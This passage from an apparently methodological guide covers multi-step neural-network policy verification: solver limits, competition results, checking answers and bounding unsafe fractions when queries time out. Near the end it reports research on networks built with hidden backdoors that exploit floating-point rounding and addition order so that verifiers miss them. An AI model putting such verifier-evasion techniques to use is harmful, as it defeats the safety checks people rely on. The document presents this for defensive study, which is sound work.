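CORA also simulates random runs to look for violations. If a run appears to violate the property, CORA encloses that single run to rule out numerical error.

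Some results apply to a different system from the one in the benchmark. In VerticalCAS, two aircraft must stay apart whatever acceleration the pilot chooses from an allowed set. The tools instead fixed the choice, either to the middle value or to the one that brings the aircraft closest together. For one starting climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety with the middle value and found a violation with the other. The violation also counts in the original benchmark, since the pilot may choose that acceleration, but the proof doesn't rule out violations under other choices.

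immrax treats the network as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. It found a violation for the single pendulum, which the other three tools proved safe. Both results can be correct, because the pendulum moves differently when its controller reacts continuously. For the spacecraft-orientation benchmark, the published table lists immrax's result as a violation, but the accompanying text describes it as a proof.

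The organisers of the 2026 competition reused the benchmarks and hardware from 2025. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, list five tools, including NNV, which did not take part in 2026. The other four returned and solved almost the same cases as before, even though JuliaReach became 2 to 3.5 times as fast on several benchmarks after its developers rewrote some of its libraries. Its time on the double pendulum, for example, fell from 40 minutes to 14.

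### Whether standard benchmarks exist

Sasaki and colleagues published results on a shared, public set of multi-step verification problems in July 2026. The claim by Marzari and colleagues, in a survey from the same month, that multi-step verification lacks standardised benchmarks is therefore too strong. Their table of tools omits all four competitors and classes NNV as a tool for single decisions, although NNV had competed on these multi-step problems the year before.

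The claim holds better for the policies the survey is about. Sasaki and colleagues describe only the docking and navigation controllers as trained by reinforcement learning, and every benchmark supplies equations for how the system moves. The benchmark networks have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The benchmarks have no common file format like the one for single-network queries. The organisers share the properties as plain text, so each team has to translate them for its own tool and could end up checking a slightly different property.

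## Choosing, enforcing and recording time and memory limits

Nobody can tell beforehand whether a solver will finish a given long query, so every query needs a time limit and a memory limit. These limits affect both how many queries end without an answer and how much the whole study costs. A sensible procedure is to:

1. run a small pilot at each horizon to see how long queries take;
2. search for violations with a cheap method;
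3. fix the limits before seeing the main results;
4. run the exact solver on every query that the cheap search did not settle;
5. log each outcome separately, as SAT, UNSAT, timeout, memory-out, error or unknown.

### Piloting each horizon

Run times rise so steeply with the number of steps that each horizon needs its own pilot. Each pilot should use a random sample of queries that includes every kind of policy. In the navigation study, 52% of cycle queries on DDQN policies ended without an answer, compared with 13% on PPO policies and 29% overall. A pilot on PPO policies alone would have badly underestimated the overall share.

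Even a fair pilot gives only a rough estimate of how many queries will be unresolved. In a random sample of 30 cycle queries from that study, about 9 would be unresolved on average, but any number from 4 to 14 would not be unusual.

A pilot also shows how many more answers a longer limit would give. If 20 of 30 pilot queries finish within 6 hours and 22 finish within 12, raising the limit from 6 to 12 hours gains two answers. The eight unfinished queries use another 48 hours in total, and the two that finish use at most 12 more between them, so each extra answer takes 24 to 30 hours. At that rate, the study's 1,560 cycle queries would yield about 100 more answers for 2,500 to 3,100 extra hours.

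### Searching for violations first

If a gradient attack, or gradient search, finds a violation, the query needs no exact solver. In the navigation study's comparison on the 2,340 collision queries, Amir and colleagues used the Basic Iterative Method, with the same margin as in the exact queries. Its success varied with the training algorithm:

| Algorithm | Violations found by exact verification | Violations found by gradient search | Share found |
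|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 765 | 405 | 53% |
| Reinforce | 761 | 671 | 88% |
| PPO | 600 | 345 | 58% |
| Total | 2,126 | 1,421 | 67% |

The search could have settled two thirds of the SAT queries without the exact solver, but it can't return UNSAT, so the 919 queries it left unresolved would still have needed the solver. Treating all 919 as safe would have made Reinforce policies appear to collide far more often than DDQN policies, when the exact results for the two are almost the same.

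A more thorough search would probably have found more. Amir and colleagues started each search only once, from the centre of the input ranges, and took 40 steps of 0.01, so no input could move by more than 0.4. The angle to the target runs from 0 to 1, so the search never reached angles below 0.1 or above 0.9. Random restarts and more steps would fix this with little extra computation.

Results from the 2026 competition for single-network verifiers (VNN-COMP) also support searching for violations first. The baseline tool SuperSimple looks for them only by gradient search, yet Ladner and colleagues credit it with 1,007 SAT answers, compared with 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. The gap was much wider for UNSAT answers, with 544 for SuperSimple and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

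Amir and colleagues consider gradient methods inadequate for queries over several steps, and left the loop queries out of the comparison. This seems too pessimistic for the cycle queries, because each one fixes the action at every step and has only 14 independent inputs. A search could adjust those 14 numbers to raise the smallest lead of "left" across the twelve copies. It might have quickly found many of the 293 known violations, and perhaps others among the unresolved queries. The 816 cycle queries that returned UNSAT would still have needed a proof.

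### Fixing the limits in advance

People who choose limits after seeing results may, for example, give extra time only to the policies they hope to deploy. Any answers from the longer runs would be valid, but a comparison between policies would no longer be fair. If the limit turns out to be too short, the fair remedy is to extend it for every query that timed out and report the answers from the second round separately.

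The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), which tests verifiers for ordinary programs, applies the same principle to its problems. The organisers freeze the problem set about two weeks before the training phase ends and leave any problem that changes after that out of the scores (Beyer and Strejček, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*).

### What a time limit measures

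A time limit can refer to elapsed time or to processor time, which is the total time used by all the processor cores. A solver that keeps four cores busy reaches a 12-hour limit on processor time after 3 elapsed hours. If the 12-hour limit is on elapsed time, the same solver can use 48 hours of processor time.

Elapsed time also depends on what else the machine is doing, so processor time is usually the fairer measure for solvers that run on ordinary processors. But processor time doesn't include work on a graphics processor, so tools that rely on one need a limit on elapsed time.

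In SV-COMP, each verifier gets 15 minutes of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four processing units per problem. A verifier that fully uses all four units reaches the time limit in less than four minutes of elapsed time. The organisers run everything on identical machines and use a free tool called BenchExec to measure and enforce the limits. BenchExec uses a Linux feature that groups a program with all the helper processes it starts. A simple script that measures only the main process can miss most of the time and memory that a solver uses.

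Amir and colleagues report limits of 12 hours and 2 GB, but they don't say whether they measured wall-clock or CPU time, or what hardware they used. Someone who repeated the study with the same limits on another machine could get a different number of timeouts. A full record would include the type of time limit, the number of threads, the processor and GPU models, the amount of memory, and the solver's version and settings.

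### How memory limits change outcomes

A solver's memory use often grows as it searches. If the solver reaches the memory limit before the time limit, the query ends as a memory-out, even if it would have finished in time with more memory.

Suppose memory use grows by 0.3 GB per hour. One query needs 9 hours to finish and another needs 20:

| Limits | Query that needs 9 hours | Query that needs 20 hours |
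|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, 2 GB | memory-out after 6.7 hours | memory-out after 6.7 hours |
| 12 hours, 4 GB | solved | timeout after 12 hours |
| 24 hours, 4 GB | solved | memory-out after 13.3 hours |
| 24 hours, 8 GB | solved | solved |

With 2 GB, the two queries look the same, although one is solvable within the time limit. The third row shows that raising the time limit may not help unless the memory limit rises too.

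No query in the navigation study reached the 2 GB limit, so more memory alone would not have prevented any of the timeouts. But if Amir and colleagues had doubled the time limit, some queries might have run out of memory instead.

The memory limit should apply to peak use, since a solver may need a lot of memory only briefly. It should also cover swap space, which is disk space that the operating system uses when main memory is full. A solver that starts swapping can become so slow that it times out, which hides the fact that it ran short of main memory. A limit on main memory doesn't cover graphics processors, which have their own memory.

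### Logging every outcome

Each outcome calls for a different response, so the log should keep them apart:

| Outcome | What to record | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | run time, violating input | – |
| UNSAT | run time, and the proof if the solver produces one | – |
| Timeout | elapsed and processor time, peak memory | more time or a faster method |
| Memory-out | peak memory, time of failure | more memory |
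| Error | error message and exit code | fixing the fault and running the query again |
| Unknown | the solver's stated reason | another method or other settings |

Timeouts and memory-outs are easy to confuse. When a program runs out of memory, Linux may kill it with the same signal that a script uses to stop it at the time limit. If the script labels every killed run a timeout, the results will count memory-outs as timeouts.

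Amir and colleagues left timeouts and failures out of their results table, but we can work out how many there were. The table lacks answers for one two-step query and 451 twelve-step queries. According to the text, only twelve-step queries timed out, none ran out of memory, and two queries failed because of internal errors in Marabou. The missing two-step answer must therefore be due to one of those errors. The missing twelve-step answers are due to the other error and 450 timeouts, a count that matches the reported timeout rate of 9.6%.

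### The computing budget

The 450 timeouts used 450 × 12 = 5,400 hours, or 225 days of continuous running if the solver handled one query at a time. Amir and colleagues give only rough times for the other queries, but if we assume plausible averages, the timeouts account for about 60% of the total:

| Queries | Number | Assumed average | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 2,340 | 10 seconds | 7 |
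| Alternating loop | 780 | 5 minutes | 65 |
| Cycle, answered | 1,109 | 3 hours | 3,327 |
| Cycle, timed out | 450 | 12 hours | 5,400 |

Doubling the limit to 24 hours could add up to 5,400 hours, or less if some queries finish early, provided the solver can save its search and resume. If it has to start again, the second round could take 10,800 hours, because it repeats the first 12 hours of every query. Choosing a suitable limit at the start takes much less time than extending it afterwards.

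The queries are independent, so they can run in parallel, but a generous memory limit can reduce how many fit on a machine at once. This can slow the study down even when most queries never use the extra memory. A machine with 64 cores and 128 GB of memory could run 64 queries at once with 2 GB each, and finish 5,400 hours of work in about three and a half days. With 8 GB each, only 16 would fit, and the same work would take two weeks.

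### Stopping hopeless queries early

Queries that time out use so much computing time that it may be worth stopping a query once it seems unlikely to finish. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kaulen, König and Hoos on this kind of dynamic termination for branch-and-bound verifiers.

One way to predict a timeout is to track how much of the search tree the solver has ruled out. Each split divides a case's share of the tree in half, so a case ruled out after five splits counts for 1/32. If the total is 3% after two hours, the full search would take about 67 hours at the same rate. The estimate can be far off, since some branches are much harder than others and finding a violation could end the search early.

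Suppose a rule like this had checked the navigation study's cycle queries after two hours and stopped 360 of the 450 that later timed out. It would have saved 10 hours on each, or 3,600 hours in total. If it had also stopped 40 queries that would have finished, the study would have lost 40 answers. We can measure this loss by letting a random sample of the queries the rule selects to stop run to the full limit.

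A query ended by an early-stopping rule is unresolved, and the log should list it as "stopped early" rather than as a timeout. Like any other limit, the rule needs to be set before the main run, because it affects which answers are missing and can therefore bias the unsafe fraction.

### Limits and scores in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP has much shorter limits. Under the 2025 rules, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance, which is one network with one property. The limits can total at most six hours per benchmark, enough for six instances of an hour each or 100 of 3.6 minutes.

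The organisers run the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each team chooses one of three types, such as one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, or one with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor. A correct answer earns 10 points, with no bonus for speed, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers also measure how long each tool takes to start and adjust its time limits accordingly.

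The 2026 competition kept these rules, although Ladner and colleagues list two benchmarks with total limits of 11.5 and 15 hours. The six-hour rule can determine the per-instance limit however hard the queries are. The benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance has 186 instances, so each gets 116 seconds. When researchers first verified these properties, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances.

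Each benchmark in the main track is worth up to 100 points after scaling, for a maximum of 2,400. These were the top four tools:

| Tool | Score | Instances solved (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |

Vibecheck was new in 2026. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

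### Why the ranking may not carry over

A 12-hour limit is about 300 times as long as the average time limit in the 2026 main track, which was 141 seconds. A tool that wins under the short limit because it solves easy queries quickly can lose under the long one.

The queries differ too. Sasaki and colleagues point out that VNN-COMP focuses on properties of the network alone. Marabou, the solver in the navigation study, did not enter in 2026, so the ranking doesn't show how it would compare with the solvers that did.

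Scoring rules also affect how tools rank. VNN-COMP gives the same points for a proof as for a violation, whereas SV-COMP gives two points for a proof and one for a violation. With SV-COMP's points, and ignoring penalties for wrong answers, NeuralSAT would overtake PyRAT in the 2026 VNN-COMP because it found more proofs, though fewer violations.

A single score can also hide that tools solve different queries. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested five CPU-based verifiers, including Marabou, on 2,500 queries about networks that recognise handwritten digits. Of these queries, 1,913 were solved by at least one verifier, but only 42 were solved by all five. Someone with many unresolved queries may therefore gain more from trying a second solver than from doubling the time limit.

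König used the default settings because most practitioners would do the same, while competition teams see the benchmarks beforehand and tune their tools to them. He also notes that a tool that runs on a graphics processor usually occupies all of it for one query, while a machine with many cores can run one query on each core. The tool that is slower on each query could therefore finish a large batch first. The safest way to choose a solver is to test two or three in the pilot, on the actual queries and hardware.

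### Comparing solvers over time

To compare solvers in a pilot, we can plot how many queries each has solved against time. Suppose two solvers attempt the same ten queries:

| Time per query | Solved by A | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 6 | 2 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 5 |
| 12 hours | 6 | 9 |

Solver A is better with a two-minute limit, and solver B is better with a 12-hour limit. The curves also show when a solver stops making progress, as A does after two minutes.

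A penalised average reduces each curve to one number by counting every unresolved query as a fixed multiple of the time limit, often 2 or 10 times the limit. With a 12-hour limit and a factor of 2, each unresolved query counts as 24 hours. If A solves its six queries in about a minute each, its average is 9.6 hours. If B solves two queries in a minute each, three in half an hour each and four in six hours each, its average is about 5 hours, so B ranks higher.

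The average run time is useful for choosing a solver, but it does not show whether the policies are safe. Swapping all the SAT and UNSAT answers while keeping the run times the same would not change the average. An unresolved query counts as 24 hours whether or not the policy is safe.

A penalised average doesn't show whether the answers are correct unless the person calculating it checks them separately. Without that check, a program that immediately returned UNSAT for every query would have an almost perfect average. SV-COMP therefore ranks verifiers by points, deducting 32 for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm, and uses processor time only to break ties. The organisers publish the results as curves of score against time, so a fast verifier that gives wrong answers does badly.

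## Checking the answers that came back

A solver can finish a query and still return the wrong answer because of a programming error, rounding or a mistake in the query. SAT answers are easier to check because each comes with a violating run that we can test. An UNSAT answer comes with no such run, so we have to check the solver's reasoning.

### Replaying a violating run

A SAT answer to a k-step query contains k states and the policy's output in each. We can check it in two passes:

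1. Feed each of the k states to the deployed network, using the same file, number format and software library as the robot. Confirm that the network chooses the action given in the answer.
2. Put a simulator in the first state only, and let the policy and the simulator produce the rest of the run. Confirm that the first state meets the starting condition and that the forbidden behaviour occurs within the k steps.

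If the first pass fails, the fault lies in the solver, its arithmetic or its copy of the network. For example, Wu and colleagues explain that Marabou merges and renumbers variables before it starts solving, so it has to translate its solution back. If only the second pass fails, the most likely cause is the transition relation.

To replay a left cycle from the navigation study, the simulator needs obstacles at the right distances in twelve directions, such as twelve thin posts around the robot. Letting the robot turn for several more circles is worthwhile because solvers satisfy equations only to within a small tolerance. The last state may therefore differ slightly from the one it should repeat, and in some systems that difference grows with each round.

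Rounding can make the replay fail when two actions score almost the same. Suppose a policy's exact scores are 2.0000001 for "left" and 2 for "right". Just above 2, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000024 apart, so both scores round to 2, and the robot may turn right. One changed action can alter the rest of the run, so longer runs have more chances to fail. This is unlikely in the navigation study, where even the smallest margin, 0.0035, is far larger than the rounding error we expect in such a small network.

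The replay also fails if the run contains a step that the environment cannot take, which an over-permissive transition relation allows.

A SAT answer that fails its replay counts as unresolved, whatever the reason for the failure. We can't count it as UNSAT because the solver stopped searching when it found this run and never ruled out the remaining cases. We can rerun the query with a tighter transition relation or a slightly larger margin, but a larger margin weakens any UNSAT answer.

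### How the competition checks violations

In VNN-COMP 2025, tools had to submit each violating input together with the network's output. Some outputs were missing, and others differed from what ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, computed from the same inputs. Kaulen and colleagues therefore ignored all submitted outputs and recomputed them. When two tools disagreed, they accepted the SAT answer only if its input produced a real violation.

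Earlier competitions also accepted violations that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this can make two contradictory answers both count as correct. For example, if the question is whether the absolute-value network can output 1.00005 with x between −1 and 1, UNSAT is right because the output can't exceed 1. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input x = 1 would count as a violation, so SAT would be accepted too.

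The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs. If an output misses its limit by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the answer to overrule another tool's UNSAT. A study of policies doesn't have to award points, so it can list these borderline answers as unresolved.

The 2026 results also show why a SAT answer that fails its check should not be recorded as UNSAT. Agate, an early-stage verifier, had 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid violating input. Of these, 661 came from one benchmark of text classifiers, where the best tools found 662 violations. Agate had probably detected most of those violations but returned no input to prove it. Recording its answers as UNSAT would have counted hundreds of real violations as proofs of safety.

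### Certificates for UNSAT answers

When a solver returns UNSAT, every branch of its search has ended in a contradiction. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou to record those contradictions in a certificate that a separate program can check.

The certificate is a tree with the same splits as the search. Each leaf usually holds a list of numbers, one for each equation in the case it covers. If we multiply every equation by its number and add the results, we get an equation that no values within the bounds can satisfy. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such numbers exist whenever the linear constraints contradict each other.

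We can write a certificate for the absolute-value network by hand. Call the outputs of its two ReLUs f₁ and f₂, so that y − f₁ − f₂ = 0. The query asks whether y can reach 1.5, and the tree splits on the first ReLU:

- **Active:** The split adds x ≥ 0 and f₁ − x = 0. The second ReLU's input is −x, which is at most 0, so f₂ = 0. The leaf holds the numbers 1 and 1, and adding the two equations gives y − x − f₂ = 0. The left side is at least 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5, so it can't be 0.
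- **Inactive:** The split adds f₁ = 0, and f₂ is at most 1. The leaf holds the number 1, which leaves y − f₁ − f₂ = 0 unchanged. The left side is at least 1.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5, so it can't be 0 either.

The checker confirms that each split covers both states of a ReLU and recomputes the sum at each leaf. It also confirms that bounds such as f₂ = 0 follow from a fixed list of rules. It doesn't search, so it can be much simpler than the solver. The checker could still contain errors, and *Marabou 2.0* mentions work on a formally verified checker. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes one and proves a version of Farkas' lemma in the Imandra proof system.

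### What certificates cost and cover

Isac and colleagues tested their method on 180 queries about the aircraft networks, of which 113 returned UNSAT. The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected only 77 of them, in 16 of the queries. The solver cvc5, which has more reliable arithmetic, then proved each of those 77 cases in under 20 seconds. All 113 UNSAT answers were therefore right, although some of the certificates were faulty.

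Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the run time on average, and checking them took less time than solving the queries. But Isac and colleagues had to switch off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so the slowdown compared with Marabou with all its features on may be larger. Two years later, Wu and colleagues reported that proof production still didn't work with parallel solving.

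Storage is a bigger concern for long horizons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that proofs can take a lot of memory even for small networks, because their size depends on the number of splits. A twelve-step navigation query has at least 420 equations, one for each ReLU input and each output. If a leaf stores one 8-byte number for every equation, it takes about 3.4 kB, so a million leaves take 3.4 GB, which exceeds the study's 2 GB memory limit. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) addresses the size of these proofs.

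In principle, the method covers multi-step queries, because an unrolled query is still a set of linear constraints and ReLUs. A linear transition relation only adds more constraints. A conditional relation, such as "if the output is positive, the inputs rise", also needs splits that the checker can recognise. Isac and colleagues tested only single decisions, so their results don't show how large certificates become over twelve steps.

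A certificate doesn't cover mistakes in the query itself, such as an incomplete transition relation. Marabou preprocesses the query before it starts producing a proof, so the certificates in this experiment don't cover preprocessing errors either.

### Testing verifiers on known violations

Most verifiers don't produce certificates, but we can test them on queries whose answers we already know. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while classifying nearby inputs correctly. They kept only the 206 violations that strong gradient attacks could not find. Any verifier that returned UNSAT on one of these queries was wrong.

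Three of the four verifiers they tested made such errors:

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on ReLUs | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | average pooling | 7 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on ReLUs | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | average pooling | 4 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh | 10 of 18 |
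| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 19 of 20 |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library both tools use. It mishandled some average-pooling layers, a bug its developers have since fixed. The two tools could therefore have agreed on a wrong UNSAT answer, so a second solver is a much better check if it shares no code with the first. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in its interaction with Gurobi, a commercial solver, but didn't find the exact cause.

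No verifier gave a false proof on the plain fully connected ReLU networks, the type used in the navigation study. This is weak evidence of Marabou's reliability, because Marabou resolved none of the 31 queries on these networks within the 100-second limit.

VNN-COMP 2026 included a version of this benchmark with 60 queries. α,β-CROWN got one wrong, its only error in the main track, and NeuralSAT got eight wrong. Ladner and colleagues don't say whether these errors were false proofs or invalid violations.

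Researchers can run a similar test on their own policies with little effort. They can take a violation that has passed its replay, narrow the input ranges around it, and rerun the solver. An UNSAT answer would reveal a fault, though a series of correct answers wouldn't rule one out.

### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Floating-point errors can also be exploited deliberately. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that break a complete verifier's robustness claims about an already trained network. Zombori and colleagues (2021) built a network that causes numerical errors in a mixed-integer solver, so that the verifier misses a hidden backdoor.

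Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested a range of verifiers on that network. Of the eight setups that produced a result, three (MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly) wrongly declared some inputs safe. All three rely on numerical optimisation.

Szász and colleagues then built networks that exploit a different weakness, which is that verifiers use exact real-valued arithmetic while the deployed network rounds at every step. The number 16,777,217 has no exact 32-bit floating-point representation, so 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. They added a neuron that computes such a sum to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and used its result to switch on a backdoor. The network was 98.11% accurate in one precision and 0.11% in the other.

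The order of additions can have the same effect. If a computer adds 512 ones first and the huge number afterwards, the total includes the ones. If it starts with the huge number, rounding removes each one as it is added. One of the networks was 0.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled one image at a time, and 98.11% when it handled ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier setups. All ten missed both the precision backdoor and the hardest of the three order-based backdoors, although the latter never activated in the eight computing environments they tried. More exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the rounding happens in the deployed network.

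An attacker has to build these networks deliberately. In an ordinary policy, rounding usually changes an action only when two scores are nearly equal. To protect an UNSAT answer against this, the query can count near-ties as violations, for example any case where the forbidden action's score is within 0.001 of the highest score. The navigation study's margin does the opposite and ignores narrow violations. Choosing the hardware, number format and library before verification and keeping them unchanged afterwards also helps.

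### Updating the tally

After these checks, each answer goes into the tally as follows:

| Answer | Result of the check | Entry in the tally |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | replay succeeds | SAT |
| SAT | replay fails | unresolved |
| UNSAT | certificate passes | UNSAT, checked |
| UNSAT | no certificate | UNSAT, unchecked |
| UNSAT | certificate fails, and solving the failed leaves again doesn't repair it | unresolved |
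| UNSAT | another method finds a violation that passes its replay | SAT |

The last case also casts doubt on the solver's other UNSAT answers, so it is worth finding the cause and rerunning any query it could have affected.

By this rule, the navigation study's UNSAT answers are unchecked, including 214 for collision queries and 816 for cycle queries. Isac and colleagues wrote in the same year that they knew of no verifier that could produce proofs for UNSAT answers. "Unchecked" means that the answers depend on Marabou having worked correctly, not that they are wrong.

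A few changes can noticeably alter the results. Suppose a study has 100 policies with one query each:

| Stage | SAT | UNSAT | Unresolved | SAT as a share of resolved queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as returned | 20 | 60 | 20 | 25.0% |
| Five SAT answers fail their replay | 15 | 60 | 25 | 20.0% |
| Two UNSAT answers turn out to be wrong | 17 | 58 | 25 | 22.7% |

If we had counted the five failed replays as UNSAT, the share in the second row would have been 15 out of 80, or 18.8%, and five policies that may well be unsafe would have appeared proven safe.

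## Calculating the unsafe fraction when some queries have no answer

Of the navigation study's 1,560 cycle queries, 293 returned SAT, 816 returned UNSAT, and 451 were unresolved. Any percentage we calculate from these counts depends on how we treat the unresolved queries.

Suppose that N queries produce S SAT answers and U UNSAT answers and leave T unresolved. Call a query unsafe if its true answer is SAT. We can then state the unsafe fraction in two ways:

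- The resolved-only fraction is S/(S + U), which leaves the unresolved queries out.
- The worst-case bounds are S/N, which counts every unresolved query as safe, and (S + T)/N, which counts every one as unsafe.

For the cycle queries, the resolved-only fraction is 293/1,109, or 26.4%, and the worst-case bounds are 18.8% and 47.7%. If all the SAT and UNSAT answers are correct, the true fraction lies between these bounds. The resolved-only fraction always lies between them too, but it can be far from the true one.

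### The error from leaving queries out

Let m be the unresolved share, T/N. Let r be the resolved-only fraction and q the unsafe rate among the unresolved queries, which nobody knows. The true unsafe fraction p is a weighted average of r and q:

p = (1 − m) × r + m × q

Subtracting p from r gives the error:

r − p = m × (r − q)

If the unsafe fraction is calculated from resolved queries only, the error is the unresolved share times the difference between the unsafe rates of resolved and unresolved queries. The error is small if few queries are unresolved, or if the unresolved ones are unsafe about as often as the rest. With 1% unresolved, it can't exceed one percentage point. With half unresolved, a 20-point difference between the two rates produces a 10-point error.

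A paper that reports only resolved queries can still be informative if it states how many it left out. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which looks for small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour, gives robustness figures only for cases where the verifier reached an answer. In its main results, 1% of cases timed out for handwritten digits, 1.6% for traffic signs and 5% for an aircraft-taxiing network, so each robustness figure can be off by at most that many percentage points. In another set of tests on the taxiing network, an average of 8.6% timed out, so the error there could matter.

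### The cycle results recalculated

Amir and colleagues report resolved-only fractions. The table adds the worst-case bounds for the 520 cycle queries on each algorithm's policies, where "unsafe" means that the policy breaks the property by at least the study's margin:

| Algorithm | SAT | UNSAT | Unresolved | Resolved-only | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 112 | 138 | 270 | 44.8% | 21.5% | 73.5% |
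| Reinforce | 125 | 282 | 113 | 30.7% | 24.0% | 45.8% |
| PPO | 56 | 396 | 68 | 12.4% | 10.8% | 23.8% |

DDQN is the least safe and PPO the safest by resolved-only fraction, but the bounds guarantee only part of this ranking. Even if all of PPO's unresolved queries are unsafe and all of Reinforce's are safe, PPO has 124 unsafe queries and Reinforce has 125, so PPO stays below Reinforce.

DDQN's range contains all of Reinforce's and overlaps the top of PPO's, so its unsafe fraction could be higher or lower than either. The reported 44.8% could be up to 23 points too high or 29 points too low.

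The comparison between DDQN and Reinforce depends on q. If the same share q of each algorithm's unresolved queries is unsafe, DDQN has more unsafe queries when

112 + 270q > 125 + 113q

which means q > 13/157, or about 8.3%. Below that rate, Reinforce is worse. A common rate above 8.3% is quite plausible, since 26.4% of the resolved queries are unsafe, but nothing in the counts proves it.

The study's overall timeout rate of 9.6% (450 of 4,680 queries) understates this uncertainty because two thirds of the queries covered only one or two steps, and none of those timed out. Among the twelve-step queries, 29% have no answer, and for DDQN more than half have none. Researchers should therefore report a separate timeout rate for each horizon and each group being compared.

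### Queries, policies and training runs

Amir and colleagues describe their percentages as shares of models, but the cycle figures are counts of queries, and each policy has two queries, one for each turning direction. DDQN's 112 SAT answers could come from as few as 56 policies, if each can get stuck turning in either direction, or as many as 112, if each can get stuck in only one.

The one result that the bounds guarantee is that PPO has fewer unsafe queries than Reinforce. They don't guarantee that PPO has fewer unsafe policies, if we count a policy as unsafe when it can get stuck in at least one direction. PPO has at most 124 unsafe queries, which could belong to 124 different policies, or 47.7% of its 260. Reinforce has at least 125, which could belong to as few as 63 policies, or 24.2%. To compare the number of unsafe policies, we would need the answers for each policy. Amir and colleagues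 refer readers to a downloadable archive for their full results.

The bounds don't account for sampling error. They describe these particular policies, but most readers want to know which algorithm to use on the next robot. Another set of random seeds would produce different policies and different counts. The five policies that share each seed probably resemble one another, so they provide less information than five independent ones. For an unsafe fraction of 24%, the standard error is about 1.9 points if we treat all 520 queries as independent, and about 5.9 points if we count each of the 52 seeds as one observation. PPO's guaranteed lead of one query is 0.2 points, so it is almost no evidence about the algorithms in general.

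*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of methods for incomplete data, calls these two kinds of uncertainty fundamentally distinct. Training more policies reduces sampling error but leaves the gap between the bounds about as wide. Resolving more queries narrows that gap, though the sampling error remains.

The timeouts also affect the study's count of unstable training runs. Amir and colleagues call a run unstable if a property holds for one of its five saved policies but fails for one saved later in training. They count 21 unstable runs out of 52 for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO.

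Each of these runs has an UNSAT answer followed by a SAT answer, and no additional answer could change that. Timeouts can hide other unstable runs, so all three counts are minimums. For example, if a run's answers are UNSAT, UNSAT, unresolved, UNSAT, UNSAT, and the missing answer is SAT, the run is unstable but isn't counted.

The undercount is probably worst for DDQN. If timeouts were random, both answers in a pair would be available 23% of the time for DDQN, 61% for Reinforce and 76% for PPO. DDQN already has the highest count, so the order may well be right. But the totals can't prove it, because PPO has 68 unresolved cycle queries, enough for each of its 51 other runs to have at least one.

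### Why timeouts are not random omissions

A time limit removes the queries that take longest to solve, and solving time depends on the policy and on the answer. The remaining queries are therefore not a random sample, so r and q can differ by more than chance.

Only an UNSAT answer requires the solver to rule out every case, which suggests that most unresolved queries are safe but doesn't prove it. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) show that some certainly are. They built 225 queries whose answer is mathematically guaranteed to be UNSAT, then ran five verifiers on them with a ten-minute limit. In one family of 14 queries, the network contains pairs of ReLUs in which either can be inactive, but never both at once. A solver that bounds each ReLU separately misses this connection. Marabou solved 2 of the 14,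 while PyRAT solved all of them in 21 seconds on average.

By contrast, the 31 SoundnessBench queries on plain ReLU networks are all unsafe, because Zhou and colleagues planted a violation in each. Marabou resolved none of them. Researchers designed both benchmarks to be difficult, so neither indicates the value of q for ordinary policies. But they show that a group of unresolved queries can be entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

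Timeouts are also related to measurable features of a query. Troxell and colleagues calculated five of these, including how loose simple bounds are and how many inputs the result is sensitive to. In an existing benchmark of image classifiers, they found a run of seven queries that at most two of the five verifiers could prove. In all seven, the sensitivity was spread over the equivalent of more than 1,000 inputs. Groups of policies that differ in features like these will have different timeout rates, even if they are equally safe.

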